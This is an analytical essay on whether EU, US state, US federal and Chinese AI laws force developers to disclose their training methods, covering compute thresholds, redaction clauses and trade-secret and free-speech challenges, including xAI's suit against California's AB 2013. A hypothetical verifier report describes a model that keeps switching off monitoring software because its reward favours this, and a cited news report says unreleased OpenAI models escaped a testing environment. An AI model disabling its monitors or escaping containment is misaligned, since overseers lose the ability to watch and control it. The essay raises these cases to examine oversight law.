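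Outside researchers would not have seen the answers, because the Defense Production Act keeps this kind of information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had not yet adopted its proposal, so no final rule outlasted the order. No federal duty has replaced it. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on federal reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

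### The executive order against state AI laws

The Trump administration has put more effort into limiting what states can require. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

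Such a standard could in theory require developers to describe their training, but the order didn't include that requirement. A president also can't repeal a state law by executive order, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt, or override, state laws. Its proposal would bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud.

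### The bills of 2026

Three proposals show how Congress might replace the state rules:

| Proposal | Would the public learn the training method? | Who might learn more? | Effect on state laws | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (June) | Not required | Licensed verifiers; a federal AI centre | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
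| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Not required | Auditors and licensed verifiers; the Commerce Department | Permanently overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | In committee |
| Senate draft (September) | Unknown | Possibly government testers | Overrides state AI laws | No published text in mid-September |

House members were still putting forward proposals in November. None of the year's bills appears to have become law by early December.

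#### The June draft

The first of these proposals is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report's ten items are similar to California's, and none concerns training.

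The draft also calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to design a template for documenting AI models. This would be the closest American equivalent to the EU's Model Documentation Form, but companies wouldn't have to use it. The suggested fields include the cutoff date of the training data but not the training method, though the agency could add a field for it.

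A company with annual revenue above $500 million would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether a company has kept its promises, but these verifiers would also judge whether its safety measures were good enough, so they would have more reason to ask about training. They would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the centre could ask to see their supporting material.

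The draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Its definition of development includes choosing training objectives, so a state couldn't require a company to explain the reward it uses in training before release. The draft would still allow laws about what happens at or after release, and California might argue that this covers its transparency report, which is due at release. The sponsors evidently disagree with that reading. According to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call, the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized" and AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, would be preempted.

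The legal research institute LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Brad Carson, president of ARI, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day, with no further action by 9 September.

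The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also leaves the training method out of the public report. It adds an item for any "substantial modification" of a model, but defines this as a significant change in how the company deploys the model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. If the hypothetical company retrained an existing model with its prediction reward and offered it to customers on the same terms as before, the company might not have to publish a report unless the result counted as a new model. The Commerce Department would write more precise criteria within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

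A company could redact trade secrets from its public report but would have to send the complete version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The complete version would include the company's training method only if the company had described it.

Incident reports are a more likely source of information about training. The bill covers any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, and lets the Under Secretary require additional information in each report. The Under Secretary could therefore adopt a rule requiring developers to explain how training contributed to an incident.

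The biggest companies would also need a licensed verifier. This applies to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems where reasonably necessary, and would report at least every six months. If the invented company's model kept switching off monitoring software, the verifier might write:

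The developer rewards the model for predicting the effects of its actions. Monitoring software interrupts the model and makes its predictions less accurate, which creates an incentive for the model to switch the software off. The developer should remove this incentive.

The Under Secretary would receive the full report. The company would publish a copy within 30 days, but it could redact the description of the reward as a trade secret if it explained what kind of information it had removed and why. The Under Secretary would have to review a redaction if the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought it was excessive. An alignment researcher could not start this review, and the bill exempts the full report from freedom of information requests.

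Suspension orders under the bill could make some information about training methods more widely public. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to describe, "with reasonable particularity", the practices or circumstances that created the risk. If a training method had created it, the order would probably have to describe that method in some form. The Secretary would publish final orders, again with trade secrets removed.

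The effect on state law is narrower and longer-lasting than in the June draft. Under section 9, states couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose information about a model's training if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. The same applies to audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, though a state might argue that the word "new" protects laws it had already passed.

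None of those laws expressly requires a company to describe its training method, so researchers would lose only the chance that a state might give them a right to read such a description. For example, New York's DIGIT could no longer require companies to explain how training had contributed to a safety incident. California's training-data law would probably survive because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive too, at least where it relies on laws that apply to every business.

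#### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in court.

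The negotiators disagreed over who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, who might learn something about how the models were trained, though many tests don't require that knowledge. A duty to prevent catastrophes could matter more after an accident, when a court would have to decide whether the company had designed its training with reasonable care.

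### What Chinese regulators can ask

China already has a rule that comes close to requiring AI providers to disclose their training methods. Seven government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the measures took effect that August. Under Article 19, when regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its annotation rules and its "algorithmic mechanisms". It must also give the regulators any technical help they need.

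The measures don't define "algorithmic mechanisms". A regulator could reasonably take the phrase to include the invented company's reward, and could ask for λ as part of the explanation. The company might reply that the phrase refers to how the finished model produces an answer, but it would struggle to insist on this because it needs the regulator's goodwill to keep its service online.

Article 19 also has no computing threshold, so it applies to small models as well as large ones. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that used a new method only in its laboratory would not have to explain it.

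As in the EU, the officials involved must keep trade secrets confidential.

### Algorithm filing

Chinese rules in force since March 2022 require a company to file its recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company must file within ten working days of launching the service. Later rules extended this duty to generative AI, and it applies to most public chatbots.

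The filing has a confidential part and a public part. In the confidential part, the company describes the algorithm's data, model and strategy, along with its risks and how the company controls them. It also attaches an assessment of the algorithm's safety. The public part explains the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and operation in general terms. The invented company's version might read:

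> The model is a neural network trained on text and software tasks. It checks the user's request for prohibited content, then writes code. It is meant to help programmers work faster.

Anyone can read this, but a researcher would learn less from it than from the 400-word field on the EU's form. The regulator also publishes lists of registered algorithms, which give each algorithm's name, company, product and main use.

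Public chatbots go through a second, more demanding registration before launch. The provider submits a safety assessment, its annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The regulator publishes the names of approved services (346 by the end of March 2025) but not these documents, so outsiders can't easily check how much companies write about their training.

The technical requirements suggest that officials care most about a model's training data and outputs. A 2024 document that sets out the safety assessment requires the provider to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent of them must be acceptable. The provider must also have at least 2,000 test questions, and could meet both requirements without mentioning reinforcement learning.

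The annotation rules may reveal more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they could show which answers a company tells its annotators to prefer, and an expert could infer a good deal about the reward from that. They would reveal much less about the hypothetical company's reward, because its software checks the model's predictions automatically.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

China has since added rules but has not created a separate duty to report new training methods. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, but this requirement does not cover how companies train their models.

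Three national standards on the security of generative AI services, training data and data annotation followed in November 2025. They give officials a firmer basis for asking how a company collects data and instructs its annotators. A company that changes its reward formula but keeps the same data and annotators could meet all three standards without drawing attention to the change.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting research on algorithms and strengthening its monitoring of AI risks, but leaves the details to other rules. Article 19 of the 2023 measures remains the clearest legal basis for a regulator to ask what a company rewarded in training.

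## When a new training method triggers a duty

None of these laws imposes a duty because a training method is new. In the EU and the three American states, a developer's duties depend mainly on how much computation it used to train a model and whether it has released the model. Article 19 of China's 2023 measures applies to any public AI service, however little computation went into its model. A company can therefore trigger all of these laws by repeating last year's method on a larger scale, but may trigger almost none if it invents a much better method and uses it to train a small model.

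### The thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training took more computation than this and the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The figure is only a rule of thumb. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP just to play chess is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be.

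The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission. The state laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and most of their duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in autumn 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

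The Commission's guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### What counts towards the total

The EU, California and New York all count computation beyond pretraining. The California Legislature counts computation used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same wording. The general rule for the EU's 10^25 threshold is that providers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, which would include reinforcement learning.

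The EU total also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a company has a model write 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to write all 100. The California and New York laws don't mention synthetic data, so a company just below 10^26 operations might argue that it can leave this computation out.

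The guidelines let providers leave out several other things:

- testing the model;
- training a separate reward model;
- training the larger model in distillation;
- failed experiments with synthetic data, and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques.

The last exclusion matters most for new methods. The hypothetical company might use a great deal of computation over a year to develop its prediction reward, and none of that computation would count towards the total for the model that uses the reward.

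Providers' estimates may also be off by up to 30 per cent. A company could estimate in good faith that a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU's upper threshold.

### Worked examples

For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate computation used in pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 covers roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The guidelines give the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, engineers usually count just the active ones.

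Take a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of training data. Pretraining uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

which is above the EU's upper threshold and below the states'. If the company then spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the state laws apply as well.

| Model | Total FLOP | EU: general-purpose model | EU: presumed systemic risk | State laws |
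|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same model with 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same model with 7 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model of similar ability trained with a more efficient new method | 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning could have the same rewards and algorithms, but the company is required to send California a report on only one of them because it trained that one for slightly longer.

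An alignment researcher would probably most like to know about the efficient model in the last row, since its developer found a way to get the same ability with about a twentieth of the computation. Its provider would still need a technical file, unless the exemption for open models applied. But the provider wouldn't have to notify the Commission, and the model would fall outside the state laws.

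The Commission could still put this model in the top tier, because it can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, but somebody would first have to notice how capable the model was. The California and New York laws contain no similar power to designate a model below the threshold.

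### Adding a new method to an existing model

Companies often apply a new method to a model they have already trained. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run and to include everything the same provider does to it afterwards. If the invented company added its prediction reward to a model that was already on sale, the Commission would therefore consider the result the same model. The company would have to update the technical file and perhaps the Model Report.

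This creates a possible gap in the Code of Practice. The Model Report must explain how a model's training differs from that of the company's *other* models, and an earlier version of the same model arguably doesn't count as another model. The company would still have to describe its current training method, but it could argue that it needn't say that the method had changed.

Under the state laws, whether a retrained frontier model needs a new transparency report depends on whether the company's own framework counts it as "substantially modified". Computation used in later training also counts toward the frontier model threshold. If the company had been selling the model that took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, another 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training would make it a frontier model.

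When a different company changes the model, the Commission generally treats it as a provider only if the changes took more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A start-up could use 10^24 FLOP to apply a completely new method to the model and have no duty as a provider to document it.

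California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model therefore probably isn't a frontier developer unless it uses enough computing power itself to qualify. A regulator could argue that the total includes the original training run, whoever carried it out.

### Release, research and internal use

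A provider puts a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It might supply the model as a download, through a chatbot or through an API.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Read literally, this means the developer of an unreleased model has no duties under this part of the Act. The Commission, however, expects providers to assess systemic risks from the start of the large pretraining run and to notify it before training ends if they can foresee that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Act's preamble supports early notification, because companies allocate computing resources in advance. A court might have to decide how far the Commission can go beyond early notification.

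Some internal use also counts as putting a model on the market. The Commission's examples include using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Using a model to keep a company's paid chatbot running might count, but using one to help staff design experiments probably wouldn't.

California and New York use the word "deploy", which covers letting an outside party use, change or copy a frontier model, or build it into other software. Giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. The invented company could therefore send its model to outside testers without publishing a transparency report, but would have to publish one before letting a customer build a product with it. A company's own use of a model is not deployment, although large frontier developers must report on the risks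 of such use.

### A new method in 2027

Suppose the invented company has signed the whole Code of Practice, already sells frontier models and has offices in California and New York. On 1 February 2027 it adopts the prediction reward for its next model and starts the training run that will take 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP.

The Commission's guidelines also let providers estimate computation from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips, the time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed in use:

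C = N × L × H × U

The company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they deliver a total of 4 × 10^19 operations a second. Training takes about 31 days and ends in early March. Employees then use the model until the company releases it on 1 October.

The table assumes that the company assesses the risks of internal use every quarter, that nothing goes seriously wrong and that none of the internal use counts as putting the model on the market.

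| 2027 | AI Office | California and New York | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Notification by 15 February, with the expected computation | Nothing about this model | Nothing | Nothing |
| March | Nothing new | Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Nothing | Nothing |
| April and May | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing |
| June | Nothing new | Second summary | Nothing | Nothing |
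| July and August | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing |
| September | Nothing new | Third summary | Nothing | Nothing |
| October | Model Report, with a general description of the new method | Transparency report | Information on using the model, but not on the training method | Transparency report and EU summary of training data |

The February notification must give the expected total to two significant figures, 1.1 × 10^26 in this case, and explain how the company estimated it. The explanation might show that the company plans to use about twice as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That would be a useful clue, but the company wouldn't have to mention the prediction reward.

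The AI Office could learn more if the company disputed that its model posed systemic risk. The Commission strongly advises companies that make this argument to describe anything that may affect the model's capabilities, including their training techniques. A company confident that a new method made its model no more capable than ordinary ones might therefore describe the method months before release. But a company with one of the most advanced models would have no reason to make the argument, because it would have little chance of winning.

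If this were the company's first model with systemic risk, the company would also need a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, according to Latham & Watkins. The AI Office would then receive another document in March, but it might not describe the new method.

New York forbids large frontier developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration. The hypothetical company has already registered and doesn't need to change its form when its training changes. If it trained and used the model only in California, New York's law might not apply before October, since the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

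The company therefore does not have to describe the method to anyone until eight months after adopting it. If the AI Office allowed the full 15 business days' grace for the Model Report, the company could take until 22 October.

A model can do damage during such a gap. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved a more advanced OpenAI model that the company had not yet released (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026)).

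The dates could be earlier. If the invented company began using the model in March to run an essential part of its paid service in the EU, the Commission could argue that the Model Report was due then. A trial with one paying customer in September could also count as release.

### Why lawmakers use computation

A developer can plan its computation before training begins, so it knows early which laws will apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* and other work from 2024 helped make this case. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites Heim and Koessler for the main advantages of compute thresholds: computation tends to rise with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

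High thresholds also spare small firms. California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced models without burdening companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged in the same law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require new legislation.

The strongest objection is that the more a new method reduces the computation needed for a given level of ability, the easier it becomes to stay below the thresholds. The Commission itself calls computation an imperfect proxy for capability. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, discusses how difficult it can be to estimate computation for complex models and to verify training runs, including ones that developers haven't declared.

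The choice of which compute to count matters more with post-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended focusing on pretraining, partly because developers would otherwise have to keep remeasuring as they changed a model. Under that approach, the example model would have stayed at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP however much reinforcement learning it went through, and the state laws would never have applied.

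Lawmakers could instead require a report whenever a developer changes its training objective, source of reward or sequence of stages. The developer would know about such a change before training, so it could report early enough. But companies and regulators would argue about whether small changes like GSPO count, and an outsider would find it much harder to check whether a company had changed its reward than whether it had used 100,000 chips. A threshold based on test scores would catch the efficient model, but the developer might not know the scores until training ends.

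### California's review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The recommendations go to the legislature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour a definition based on computation over one based on novelty. The department must also consider input from academics, industry and the open-source community, and align its recommendations with any federal definition where that fits the law's purpose.

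It could still recommend a lower threshold, or add a capability test to cover models like the one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* treats the question of which companies to cover as unsettled in California. The answer may soon matter more, because on 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

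The review covers only who must report. Even if the legislature accepted a definition that included every company with an important new training method, it would still have to amend another part of SB 53 to require those companies to describe the method.

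## How trade-secret law shields training methods

If a legislature required companies to describe their new training methods, the companies would object that the methods are trade secrets, and they would often be right.

### Why a training method qualifies

The clearest wording is in the version of the RAISE Act that New York repealed. The New York State Senate's 2025 text defined a trade secret as almost any business, scientific or technical information, and listed "method, technique, process, procedure, program, or code" among its examples. The information had to be valuable because others who could profit from it didn't generally know it and couldn't readily find it out by proper means, and its owner had to make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

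The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue in federal court over stolen secrets, uses nearly the same definition. EU Directive 2016/943 sets similar conditions without listing examples. The directive also protects information whose separate parts are public, as long as people in the field don't generally know how the parts fit together. This suits training methods, since most of them combine published algorithms.

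In the example of the invented company and its prediction reward, reinforcement learning itself is not a secret. But the company's reward formula, the value of λ that works, the checks that stop the model from making vague predictions, and a list of the versions that failed would all save a rival months of experiments.

The second condition is easy for an AI company to meet. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes xAI's precautions for its training data. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and get time-limited access to only the datasets they need, and the company runs simulated break-ins.

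A general description of a training method can also be a trade secret. A company can say that it uses reinforcement learning after pretraining without helping its rivals. But saying that it rewards the model for predicting the effects of its actions might disclose its most valuable idea, because a good engineer at a rival could work out much of the rest.

### How a company can lose the secret

Publication ends trade-secret protection. If an employee posts the reward formula online and it becomes common knowledge, the company can sue the employee, but the formula is no longer a trade secret.

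Both the American act and the EU directive allow a rival that independently invents the same reward to use it. They also generally allow reverse engineering, although working out λ from a finished model would be very hard. The first company can still sue anyone who steals the formula, until the rival publishes it or so many companies discover it that it becomes common knowledge in the field.

A company does not necessarily lose trade-secret protection by disclosing a training method to a regulator in confidence. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires AI Office officials to keep such information confidential, so a company can describe its reward in a Model Report without losing the trade secret.

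The Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects some whistleblowers. An engineer may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither this protection nor SB 53's whistleblower protection covers disclosure to an outside researcher.

### The redaction clause

California's SB 53 and the final RAISE Act let a developer redact the documents it publishes, but only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The clause is nearly identical in the California Legislature's text and in New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

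The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The invented company might publish this:

> During reinforcement learning, we also reward the model for [one sentence about the reward, withheld as a trade secret].

An alignment researcher would at least learn that the reward has an unusual component.

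Neither version of the clause appoints anyone to check redactions. An attorney general could argue that a redaction was unnecessary and that the company had therefore failed to publish what the law requires, but would first have to suspect a problem and obtain the full text, probably with a subpoena. Because of the five-year rule, investigators could still demand the missing sentence if a model released in October 2027 caused a disaster in 2030. A researcher has no right under either version to see the sentence or to have anyone review the redaction.

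The clause, though, matters mainly when the training is itself a safeguard. The published documents don't have to describe most training methods, so a company can leave out its reward without redacting or justifying anything, or keeping a record under the clause. Readers learn less from this omission than they would from a redaction, which would at least show that something was withheld.

### When forced publication is a taking

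If lawmakers required companies to publish their methods, the companies could invoke the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. *Monsanto* established that a trade secret can count as property.

Monsanto gave the federal government health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and objected when the law let officials disclose the data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court decided the case based on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. There was no such guarantee before that period. Monsanto submitted later data knowing that officials might disclose it, so it couldn't reasonably expect that data to stay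 secret.

Lawmakers are therefore in a stronger position if they announce early that companies must publish their training methods. A company that designs a reward in 2028, when the law already requires publication, has a weaker claim than one that designed its reward in 2025.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) was better for companies. Massachusetts had ordered tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients by weight, and the state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because permission to sell a legal product wasn't a special benefit that companies received in exchange for their secrets. It also held that a state must show more than a possible benefit before destroying a valuable trade secret. An AI company could argue that a list of its training stages and rewards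 closely resembles a list of ingredients by weight.

*Reilly* doesn't bind courts in California, which follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected drugmakers' challenge to an Oregon law that could make their trade secrets public. The court used three factors to judge whether forced publication was a taking: the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. None supported the drugmakers' challenge to the law as a whole.

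The drugmakers' association, PhRMA (2026), argues that the ruling means companies can never bring such claims, but PhRMA lost the case and has an interest in describing the ruling as that severe. The Supreme Court has asked the federal government whether to hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

The redaction clause makes SB 53 and the RAISE Act hard to challenge on this ground. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) calls SB 53's redactions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of such claims but also somewhat limits transparency.

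### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's right to keep quiet as well as its right to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that courts apply when a law makes a company publish something:

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Few laws survive |
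| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without demanding more than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial, though courts disagree about its scope | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden. Most laws survive |

Courts have become less predictable about which test to use. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and upheld a city rule requiring shops to warn customers about mobile phone radiation. In 2024 it applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they deal with subjects such as hate speech and misinformation.

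Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts about a product rather than judgments. By that standard, "list the stages of training and what you rewarded in each" is a better requirement than "explain whether your training might make the model deceptive". But the first is also far more likely to expose a trade secret, so a law that avoids one constitutional problem can make the other worse.

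Courts treat a disclosure as commercial speech partly because it helps people decide what to buy. A state that wanted companies to publish λ to help alignment researchers would also struggle to explain how it would help a customer choose a chatbot.

Requirements to report to the government are easier to defend. According to PhRMA, *Stolfi* applied only intermediate scrutiny to requirements that companies report to the government about specific products. A state that wants to learn about training methods therefore has a legal as well as a political reason to collect the information in confidence.

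### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The most direct test of these arguments so far concerns AB 2013, California's law on training data. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The law has no size threshold and covers systems released since 2022. It exempts some systems used only for security, aircraft or national defence.

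Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the summary's 12 topics. They include:

- where the datasets came from, who owns them and how large they are;
- what the data does for the system;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

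The last two topics touch on training methods, but none covers rewards or algorithms. The invented company could comply without mentioning its predictions.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. Its motion makes three claims: that the law takes its trade secrets without paying for them, that it compels speech, and that it is too vague. On the last point, xAI complained that it couldn't tell whether a high-level summary meant 100 words or 100 pages.

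Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had argued in generalities, without alleging that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI's motion is similarly general. To show why sources matter, it describes how an unnamed developer might train a legal AI on documents that its rivals had overlooked.

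A company challenging a law on training methods could avoid that mistake by showing the judge its formula under seal, along with the months of failed experiments behind it, and explaining exactly what a rival would gain. Its takings claim would probably be much stronger than xAI's.

Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and thought it too early to say whether California had asked for more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but that wasn't enough for an injunction. He also found the vagueness claim premature, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" freely in its own complaint.

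xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force meanwhile, and Bernal has paused his own proceedings. Even a win for xAI at this stage might bring only temporary relief.

The court's reasoning could matter more than which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling applying strict scrutiny could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to those laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who supports California in the case, told Transformer that he expects the courts to lean towards the state.

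### The case for secrecy and the replies

xAI's main argument is about competition. Companies won't spend heavily on new products, it says, if they can't protect the methods behind them. It adds that consumers care about how well a model performs, and that only rivals have the expertise to use technical details about its training.

That last claim leaves out independent alignment researchers, who have the expertise and usually no competing product to sell. It also depends on nobody explaining the details to everyone else. The Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* quotes an institute lawyer who argues that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public gets to know about them.

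Companies also give safety as a reason. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the training method, among other details, citing both competition and the safety implications of such models. The safety concern is reasonable for some methods. For example, a reward that makes a model better at long software tasks would also help someone building a hacking agent. The concern is much less convincing for a method that makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor, though a company might still want to keep that method from its rivals.

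The usual reply to trade-secret objections is that a general description is enough. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares AB 2013's summaries to an ingredient label and points out that the law doesn't ask for algorithms or source code. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted summaries without apparent difficulty. This reply works well for data, because a description such as "public websites and licensed books" reveals little, but less well for training methods, where the general idea may itself be the secret.

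Lawmakers could let companies delay publishing their training methods, much as patent offices usually publish an application after 18 months. If the same delay ran from release, a company that released its model in October 2027 would describe the method in April 2029. Researchers would have to wait as long as rivals, and by then the company might have replaced the model. Patent law also gives inventors the right to stop others from using an invention in return for disclosing it, whereas a disclosure law would offer companies no such right.

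The government could also pay companies for the secrets it makes them disclose. xAI argues that California may enforce AB 2013 against it only if the state compensates it, and in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court told Monsanto to seek compensation instead of blocking the law. Setting the price would be difficult because a court would have to estimate how long the hypothetical company could have kept its reward secret, without knowing whether a rival was about to discover the same thing.

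## What developers have published about training under these laws

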